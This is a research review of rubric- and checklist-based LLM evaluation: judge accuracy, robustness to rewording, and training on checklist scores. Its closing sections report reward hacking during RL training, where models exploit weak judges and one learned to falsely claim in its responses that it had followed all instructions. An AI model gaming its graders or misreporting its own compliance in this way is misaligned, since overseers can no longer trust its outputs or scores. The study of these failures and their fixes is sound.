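### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets in which people had already marked the better response. About 60% of the requests are for chat or coding. The rest cover science and math, precise instruction following, and safety.

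Experts wrote a checklist for each request without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer then merged their versions, keeping the essential items they agreed on. Most checklists have four to six items.

Each judge then chose the better response in every pair under three conditions: with no checklist, with a checklist it had written itself, and with the experts' checklist.

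| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Experts' checklist | Gap between checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

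The gap is about 27 points for most judges and only slightly smaller for the strongest ones. Every judge except DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini gained less than 5 points of accuracy from using its own checklist.

In a smaller test on 100 pairs, people also applied both kinds of checklist:

| Who applied the checklist | Experts' items | Gemini's items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

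On these pairs, performance fell by about 30 points when Gemini's checklist items replaced the experts', whether people or Gemini applied them. It fell by only 7 to 9 points when Gemini replaced people in applying the items.

More computation didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of model-written samples from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the models revise their checklists changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. But with just two items picked at random from the experts' checklist, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%.

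### A request with missing information

One request in RubricBench is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user doesn't give an interest rate. One response asks for it, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result.

The experts' checklist has three items, here slightly shortened:

1. Does the response point out that key information, such as the interest rate, is missing?
2. Does it avoid a specific calculation based on guessed values?
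3. Does it ask the user for the missing information?

The response that asks for the rate meets all three, and the other meets none. The model-written checklist instead tests whether the arithmetic is right under the assumed rate. The response that asks for the rate contains no number, so even a more careful judge would fail it on this checklist.

The experts have a good reason to object to guessing, because the user could mean either a single deposit of 120,000 or 120,000 a year. With annual compounding, a single deposit grows to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%.

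But item 2 is stricter than many users would be. A response that gave both results as examples and then asked for the actual rate would fail the item, though many people would find it the most useful answer. The experts also had to guess what the user wanted.

Model-written checklists did worst on safety requests, where the right response is often a refusal. Models tended to write items that required the harmful content, so refusals failed those items. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25% of these pairs with its own checklists and on 91% with the experts'. Safety requests are 7% of the benchmark, so they account for about 5 points of Gemini's overall 27-point gap.

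### Missing, invented and needless items

Zhang and colleagues also compared the items directly, using two measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of the experts' items that match at least one model-written item.
- The *invented share*, which they call the hallucination rate, is the share of model-written items that match none of the experts'.

Suppose the experts wrote 5 items and a model wrote 15. If 4 of the model's items match 2 of the experts', coverage is 2/5, or 40%, and the invented share is 11/15, or 73%. Five published methods of writing checklists scored as follows:

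| Method | Items per checklist | Coverage | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval may have the best coverage because people write its starting questions.

An "invented" item can still be a good one. Two items match only if essentially the same responses would satisfy both, so a sensible item that is slightly broader than the experts' version counts as invented. The experts had also left out anything they considered inessential. By contrast, about two thirds of the model-written InFoBench items that Furuhashi and colleagues examined matched an expert's item.

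The measured overlap between model-written and human-written checklists depends heavily on the rule for deciding whether two items match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written items with physicians' items from HealthBench. The overlap score, which combines coverage and precision, was about 0.5 under a lenient rule and as low as 0.1 under a strict one. The accuracy results don't depend on a matching rule, so they are better evidence that model-written checklists are worse.

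Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary and how rigid each item was, on scales from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating for necessity to 17.9% of the model-written items and 10.1% of the expert-written ones. It gave the highest rating for rigidity to 12.8% of the model-written items and 7.7% of the expert-written ones. For example, when a user asked for a program that converts database queries, one model-written item required a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned.

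These differences look too small to explain a 27-point gap by themselves. Missing items probably matter more, given how well Gemini did with only two of the experts' items.

Models may be able to think of the right checklist items but fail to choose them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this on legal due diligence, where a reviewer checks a company's contracts and records before a deal. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the documents in five ways and pooled the resulting items. On four test tasks, the pool covered 87.6% of the items that senior lawyers had written. Sixty well-chosen items would have been enough to reach that coverage, but the top 60 from an automatic ranking covered only 34.9%.

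The crude ranking method favored items resembling many others in the pool, so a better method might recover much of the loss. The test was also small, and the same model both wrote the items and decided which ones matched.

### How far the gap carries over to ordinary requests

RubricBench deliberately uses misleading pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

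- The request was complex, with several stated or implied requirements.
- The worse response looked better on the surface, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- Model judges made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the pair.

The last two conditions lower unaided accuracy by construction, which is how DeepSeek V3.2 could score 38.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They probably also widen the gap between human-written and model-written checklists, because a model-written item about detail or clear structure rewards the same features that made the worse response look better.

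On ordinary pairs, the response with more detail and better structure is often the better one, so a generic checklist does less harm. If one ordinary pair in five were misleading, and the gap were 27 points on those pairs and zero on the rest, the overall gap would be about 5 points.

The gap is also smaller when the request states its requirements. On RubricBench's instruction-following requests, the experts' checklists beat the judge's own by 11 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 8 with DeepSeek V3.2.

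*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the RubricBench comparison with GPT-OSS-120B and found a similar gap, 59.0% against 83.1%. Across five judges, however, average scores were practically the same with and without self-written checklists, so the study didn't confirm that a judge's own checklist is better than none. GPT-4o mini scored 56.1% without a checklist, far above the 40.2% in the original study, and 51.8% with its own checklists.

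On three broader benchmarks of human preference, GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy fell from 87.0% with no checklist to 78.5% with checklists it wrote itself. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.7% on one set of ordinary chat requests, but rose from 67.5% to 70.2% on precise instruction following. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it required the judge to ignore anything not on the checklist and to pick a winner even when the items favored neither response. These benchmarks have no expert-written checklists, so they can't be used to measure the gap between expert-written and self-written checklists on ordinary requests.

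Models and experts also write different checklists for professional requests that weren't chosen to be misleading. *GenRubric* (2026) covers 700 requests in medicine, finance, law and research, each with responses from eight models. When the responses were ranked using Qwen3.5-397B's checklists and then using the experts' checklists, the two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.29.

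Skalnes and colleagues tested whether raising a response's score on a model-written checklist also raises its score on a physician-written one. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench requests, then edited each response as little as possible so that it would pass every item on the model-written checklist. If the two checklists measured the same things, the edited response would also pass more of the physicians' items.

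Editing responses to pass model-written checklist items mostly didn't help them pass items written by physicians. With checklists by Claude Opus 5, the net gain was 11% of the physicians' items that the original responses had failed. With checklists by two other models, the gain wasn't clearly above zero. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its responses to fail every model-written item, the edited responses also failed 55–70% of the physicians' items that the originals had passed.

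A model-written checklist may therefore detect a serious decline in quality without showing how to improve a good response. The second result is less impressive than it looks, though, because a response edited to fail every item on any sensible checklist will be bad in many ways. Editing responses to pass the physicians' items also did little to raise their scores on the model-written items. The experiment shows that the checklists measure different things, but it doesn't show which checklist measures the right ones.

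### Borrowing from similar requests

One way to improve a model-written checklist is to show the model what experts wrote for similar requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) did this with HealthBench. For each new request, a search program found the 20 most similar requests in a training set, and Qwen3 14B received the physicians' checklist items for those requests before writing its own.

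By one measure of text similarity, the share of physicians' items that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of invented items fell from 56% to 42%. But the share of item pairs within a checklist that overlapped rose from 13% to 17%.

Dhole and Agichtein then had a small judge score 300 responses by physicians, once with the model's items and once with the physicians' items, and compared the scores:

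| What the model saw before writing | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.43 |
| Random examples | 0.47 |
| Examples from similar requests | 0.50 |
| Examples from similar requests, with the model's reasoning turned off | 0.55 |

Choosing similar examples instead of random ones accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.12 gain, and with 300 responses, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Turning off reasoning helped more.

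The examples also taught the model how HealthBench awards points. In one request, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten items and gave five of them negative points. Negative points are meant for faults, but all five items describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so a response that did everything right would score zero. After seeing similar checklists, the model made this error in only one of its five negative items. Yes/no items without negative points would avoid the problem.

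Dhole and Agichtein also found that checklists written with similar examples were better at distinguishing physicians' responses from deliberately poor ones. But this is a weak test of a checklist, because when Skalnes and colleagues repeated it, even the physicians' own items favored the physicians' responses only about 60% of the time.

### Learning items from pairs of responses

Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor checklists because they describe good responses in general, when the useful items are those that separate two close candidates. Their method learns such items from about 36,600 pairs in which people had marked the better response:

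1. GPT-OSS-120B reads each pair and writes items that the better response satisfies more fully.
2. A program removes near-duplicates and collects the rest in a bank of about 1,000 items.
3. A small neural network learns which items suit which requests, and each item gets a weight.
4. For pairs that the system gets wrong or barely right, GPT-OSS-120B writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse, and then adds items that expose the difference.

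After three rounds, the bank is fixed. For a new request *x*, the network picks six items without seeing the responses, and the judge compares the responses on each. The first response wins if

Σ_i α_i(x) · w_i · z_i > 0

Here z_i is positive if the first response does better on item *i* and negative if the second does, w_i is the item's weight, and α_i(x) is its relevance to the request.

With these items, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as the 83.1% it scored with the experts' checklists. Four other judges scored between 77% and 82% with the same bank, so the items don't work only for the judge that helped write them.

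Still, there is reason to doubt that the method has learned to write checklists as well as experts do. Its training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test, but the bank could reflect preferences specific to HelpSteer3's annotators.

A single item from the bank reached 81.5% accuracy, and giving the six items equal weight lowered accuracy to 64.3%. Apparently, one or two heavily weighted items decide most pairs. For instance, an item that penalizes unrequested content would do unusually well on a benchmark where the worse response is often the longer one. On the three broader benchmarks, the method scored 87.2%, about the same as the judge without a checklist.

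The learned items and the experts' items also succeed on some different pairs. Both led to the right choice on 798 pairs, only the learned items did on 152, only the experts' did on 155, and neither did on 42. When one user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school, the learned items favored a neat list of suggestions, while the experts had an item requiring the revised text. A developer who wants to know whether a model did what the user asked needs that item, even if the two methods are equally accurate overall.

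### Using another model's criteria

A checklist would be less useful if only the model that wrote it could apply it consistently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with the GER-Eval framework. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote criteria for a task, and other models used them to score the same texts. The criteria were dimensions to rate, such as coherence, rather than yes/no items.

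For replies in casual conversation, other models' scores on most criteria correlated well with those of the model that wrote the criteria. The correlations were 0.67 to 0.90 for Llama's criteria. They were also high for GPT-4o's coherence and depth criteria, but only 0.20 to 0.59 for its humor and politeness criteria.

For summaries of biomedical papers, nearly all the correlations were below 0.3, and some were negative. Siro and colleagues conclude that specialized criteria don't transfer well between models. But the models' scores also correlated weakly with people's ratings when humans wrote the criteria (−0.09 to 0.30). The low agreement may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging biomedical summaries more than differences in how models understand one another's criteria.

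### Requirements that the user never states

The experts who wrote RubricBench's checklists included requirements that a request only implies. A walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. The survey by Chen and colleagues calls such criteria "implicit-expectation" rubrics.

Including them brings a checklist closer to what users want but makes it depend more on the writer's judgment. Most people would agree about the rest breaks, fewer would agree that the tour should include a café, and hardly anyone would call a list of museum prices a requirement. Writers who add too few of these items miss real requirements, and adding too many produces the needless items that Zhang and colleagues found in model-written checklists.

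XIFBench avoids the problem by telling the item writer not to infer anything, which suits a narrow test of instruction following. But a response that planned a tour for elderly people with a climb of 300 steps would pass such a checklist.

For a broader test, an evaluator can group stated and implied items separately and report a score for each group. A model that fails a stated item has clearly not followed the instruction, but a failure on an implied item needs checking because the item itself could be wrong.

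### One checklist for different users

Even a carefully written checklist applies the same criteria to everyone who sends the same request. The savings question could come from a teenager who wants a rough idea and might be satisfied with an example at 3%, or from someone planning a pension who needs the actual rate. The experts' checklist suits the person planning a pension better, but the request doesn't show which of them is asking.

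Some preferences don't correspond to any checkable requirement. Of the 42 RubricBench pairs that both the learned and the expert-written items got wrong, Sun and colleagues attributed 18 to taste. In the MultiPref data that Pan and colleagues analyzed, other people's ratings contradicted a person's overall choice far more often than that person's own ratings did. A checklist built from the average user's expectations would also contradict individual users' choices more often than their own ratings do.

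An evaluator could fit a checklist to one user's past choices, as Sun and colleagues did with a large group of people. But they had tens of thousands of comparisons, and most individuals will make only a small fraction of that number. The checklist could also reflect habits in the user's choices that have nothing to do with quality.

Users can write or edit their own items with much less data, but they don't always know their criteria in advance. Siro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people developed criteria with a model's help and often discovered what they wanted only after seeing some outputs, an effect known as "criteria drift". Users could revise their items after reading a few responses. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator would then need to regrade every model with the revised checklist, preferably on responses the user hasn't seen.

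## Stability under rewording, a change of judge and training

A good measure of quality changes when responses get better or worse and stays the same otherwise. Researchers can test this by altering something that shouldn't matter, such as the phrasing of a prompt, and checking whether the judge's verdicts change. Most tests of this kind have used overall grading, so they provide only indirect evidence about checklists.

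### Predicting verdicts without the response

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had four small models respond to HealthBench conversations and used Qwen2.5 7B to judge the responses against the physicians' checklist items. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the item, without the conversation or the response.

The classifier's balanced accuracy on items held back from training was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the responses. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions with their own checklists.

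An innocent explanation is that some items are harder to meet. If models met half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a program that recognized the hard items could predict 90% of verdicts correctly without reading any responses, even if the judge never made a mistake. The items that the judge marked as failed were longer on average, which is consistent with this explanation because longer items usually ask for more.

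To test whether difficulty was the whole explanation, Bagaria and colleagues kept the item fixed and changed the response. For each of 493 items, Mistral 7B wrote one response meant to meet the item and one meant to violate it. The judge accepted the first and rejected the second in only 37.7% of pairs, while a judge flipping a coin would do so in 25%. It accepted 59% of the responses written to pass and 40% of those written to fail. Difficulty can't explain this result, because both responses in a pair were graded on the same item. But some responses may not have met or violated the item as intended, though the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

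Another experiment reversed the meaning of each item and kept the response fixed. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. An unchanged verdict can be correct, though. For 82% of Gemma's responses, the judge answered "no" to both the original item and its reverse. A response that never mentions the adult dose, for example, fails both "States that the adult dose is 500 mg" and "States that the adult dose is not 500 mg".

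These experiments show that a weak judge's verdicts can depend too little on the response. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established that an item's wording causes the verdict. A useful test would be to predict physicians' verdicts from the same text. If those were just as predictable, the difficulty of the items would probably explain the predictability. The researchers used only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

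### Rewording the response

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software that rewrites responses and checks whether a judge still gives the expected grade. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick with overall grading. The judges gave yes/no verdicts on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and scores from 1 to 6 on student essays from the PERSUADE dataset. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over all four.

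| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Blank lines added or removed | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 82.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | – | 47.5% |
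| Rewritten so that the correct verdict reverses | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes do more harm than paraphrasing. The HarmBench results support this, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time when the text was unchanged and 35% of the time after changes to blank lines, so the second figure is almost no evidence about the effect of blank lines. The judges usually missed by about a point, so their errors matter less than the low percentages suggest.

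The samples were also tiny, with about ten responses per judge in most tests. If a judge is right on 7 out of 10, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 40% to 89%. The harness is more valuable for letting evaluators test their own judges than for these preliminary results.

A judge may answer the same prompt differently each time, which complicates all such tests. If a judge answers "yes" to an item 90% of the time, two runs with the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. *JudgeSense* (2026), a set of 880 cases with two phrasings of each instruction, treats this as a central difficulty, because disagreement after a rewording reflects both the change in wording and this noise. An evaluator should therefore also repeat the original prompt and compare the two rates of disagreement.

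In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, paraphrasing the responses changed the average checklist score by only about one point. Individual scores could have changed more, since increases and decreases would offset each other in the average.

### Rewording the prompt

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's instructions instead of the responses. They made three variants of each prompt: one with typos in five words, one with three added line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven judges then gave overall ratings for qualities such as fluency and helpfulness, without checklists.

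Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a text from the way a judge uses the rating scale:

P(score is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β_k)])

In this formula, θ is the text's quality, β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between texts. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, while θ stays the same.

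Choi and colleagues used two measures of stability. For *prompt consistency*, they calculated how much quality varied among texts with the same score under each version of the prompt. They accepted a standard deviation across versions of up to 10% of the mean. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't due to estimation error, and they required at least 0.7.

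GPT-4o met both standards on six of the 14 qualities of text, Gemini 2.5 Flash on three and Qwen3 30B on none. More detailed instructions generally made ratings more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural a chat reply sounded, the variation between prompts fell from 28% to 10% with a detailed prompt, and to 1% when it also reasoned before answering. Checklists are detailed instructions too, so they might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test them.

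These statistics don't show how often a typo changes a score, which most evaluators would want to know. Marginal reliability also depends on how much the texts differ, a problem Zhu also found with KR-20. That may be why all seven judges had low marginal reliability, from 0.34 to 0.53, when rating whether chat replies were understandable.

### Replacing the judge

Developers often replace a judge with a newer or larger model and expect better verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The judges' task was mostly to choose the better of two responses, so this was also a test of overall grading.

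The researchers made 18 comparisons between a model and the next one in its family, across three sets of pairs. Only two showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were for the upgrade from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also raised it on Arena votes. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

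The better judges were less biased but still not reliable. Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of LLMBar pairs when the responses switched places, and the newest MiniMax model did so in 14.7%. Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because a judge usually made the same mistake each time. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

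Using different judges doesn't remove shared mistakes either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges contradicted the human label on 34% of Arena comparisons. The paper also introduced a risk score that takes into account whether verdicts change with the order of the responses or the judging criteria. The error rate was 19.5% in the half of comparisons that the score rated safest.

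Two equally accurate judges can give different scores, because they can make mistakes on different items or one can be lenient where the other is strict. This happens with checklists too. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B to grade gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, the model's score at low reasoning effort was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on the harder part of the benchmark. The model also scored higher at low effort than OpenAI had reported for high effort.

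Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not reliably correct for a lenient judge. Gemma was especially lenient on items written for a single conversation, so the correction would depend on the mix of items. It can also depend on the model being graded. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), switching the HealthBench Professional judge from Qwen3.8 27B to GLM-5.3 Flash raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by 3.6 points and GLM-5.2's by 0.1, and reversed the order of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B.

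Rankings are often more stable than scores. In the same study, splitting every compound item lowered scores by about 1 to 3 points but did not change the models' order under either judge. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a strict GPT-5.1 judge gave all 11 models fewer "met" verdicts than a judge trained to match physicians. A developer can therefore be more confident comparing models graded by the same judge than comparing scores from different papers.

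### When the checklist matters more than the judge

CheckEval's yes/no items raised agreement between judges, which suggests that a good checklist makes the choice of judge less important. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives the clearest evidence for this, though it tested written reports instead of chat. With six hand-written items, different judges accepted between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports. Putting the same six requirements into one paragraph, or scoring each from 1 to 5, hardly changed the result, and the judge caught every flawed report in all three formats.

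A model-written checklist for the same reports was far too strict. Judges using it accepted 0% to 4.2% of the correct reports, and the share rose only to 5.6% after a model had reviewed and reworded the items three times. Without any criteria, the judges accepted every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that left out a finding, because the prompt included no instruction to check for completeness.

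In this test, the result depended on the content of the checklist, and its format and the choice of judge made little difference. The judges also agreed closely when they used the bad checklist, so their agreement was not evidence that the checklist was good.

Judges differ even less when they have the correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) graded exam answers with several inexpensive models and found that the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. Removing the grading criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered a measure of agreement between judges from 0.89 to 0.63 and inflated the scores. Most chat requests have no official answer, so there is little reason to expect the same stability there.

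### Training on checklist scores

Training is a harder test of a measure than rewording. A model rewarded for high checklist scores will learn whatever raises them, including ways to exploit the checklist's gaps or the judge's mistakes. If checklist scores measure quality well, training on them should also raise the model's scores on other measures.

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tried this with Qwen2.5 7B. They started with 130,000 requests from real users:

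1. Small models answered each request, and Qwen2.5 72B listed the ways a response could fail, turning them into weighted yes/no items.
2. The 7B model wrote two responses to each request.
3. The 72B model rated each response on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Where a program could check the item, they averaged in its verdict too.
4. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the 7B model to prefer the response with the higher weighted score.

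They also trained the model on overall scores that the same 72B judge gave without a checklist, and on scores from two *reward models*, which learn from people's choices to predict which response people will prefer. The table includes one of these, Skywork. Requests in the FollowBench benchmark have up to five constraints.

| Measure | Before training | Checklist scores | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model |
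|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four scores | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| InFoBench, share of items met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, strict pass rate | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 |

Training on checklist scores improved all six results, while training on the same judge's overall scores improved none. The programs that checked some items don't explain the whole difference, because the model's strict pass rate on FollowBench was still 73.8 without them.

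The paper's title is only half right. Checklists written from requests mostly improved instruction following, and they were better than Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences, for meeting constraints. Skywork lowered the IFEval and FollowBench scores, but it raised both AlpacaEval win rates much more than checklists did and did slightly better on Arena-Hard.

The largest gain from checklists was on InFoBench, which also uses a checklist and a model judge, so it is the least independent test. IFEval is more independent because it grades responses with programs, and the gain there was only 1.3 points. The gain of 0.9 points in AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate could easily be chance.

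In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added the same general-quality item to every checklist, to check whether the response addresses the request directly, without off-topic information, and in a suitable tone. This item had the maximum weight and may account for some of the improvement in win rates.

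### Training for a perfect checklist

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. Its benchmark has 402 single requests, 736 longer conversations and 507 conversations with a system prompt. Experts wrote all the prompts and checklists, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. The main score is the strict pass rate, with o3-mini as the judge. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.9%.

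The researchers first trained Llama 4 Maverick to write checklists like the experts'. They then trained another copy to judge responses against the checklist items, which raised its agreement with human labels from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. Finally, they trained the chat model with a reward of 1 if its response met every item and 0 otherwise.

The model's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on MultiChallenge, a separate benchmark of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. Its IFEval score barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%), but it had little room to improve. The paper gives no win rates, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained model's responses.

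A model rewarded for the share of checklist items it met, rather than only for meeting all of them, scored 53.6% on AdvancedIF. He et al. suggest that the strict reward encourages the model to finish the whole task. The strict reward also matches the benchmark's scoring rule, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. The paper lists 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's scores on the three parts of the benchmark average 52.8%.

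### Higher scores without better responses

Training can also raise the checklist score while the responses get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguish two causes, the judge's mistakes and the checklist's omissions, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts.

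At regular intervals, the researchers looked at items that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting part of a compound item, assuming something the response hadn't said, or accepting a related point in place of the required one.

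The stronger judge gave better verdicts, but they didn't make up for what the checklist left out. After training with the stronger judge, judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges that didn't see it preferred the untrained one. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the checklists mostly rewarded completeness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same conflict in medicine, where the trained model's answers were four times as long as before training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length wasn't the whole problem, since shortening the answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the physicians' criteria.

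The results for ordinary chat were better. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on checklist scores for dialogue raised its Arena-Hard result from 12.9 to 17.3, and both judges that never saw a checklist preferred the trained model to the untrained one. Checklist training can therefore help in some domains despite the bad result in medicine, where an answer often depends on one decision.

### What reduced the problem

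A stronger training judge helped most with mistaken verdicts. On HealthBench, the model Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Extra checklist items can block particular ways of misleading the judge. The model trained by He et al. had learned to claim in its responses that it had followed all the instructions, which misled the judge. He et al. added two items to every checklist, one ruling out such self-evaluation and one requiring a complete response. They report that this solved the problem but support the claim with examples rather than a measured rate.

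Grouping items recovered part of the loss in the medical experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also combined grouping with a condition that cancels a group's credit, for example when a response delays urgent care. The combination raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and also raised the checklist score.

Other methods change the checklist before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random items at each step so that the model can't keep optimizing for the same list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty checklists before training.

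Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the checklist in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the checklist. The two likelihoods move closer as the model learns what the checklist rewards. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking. The training judge's score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it, even after the panel's score had stopped improving.
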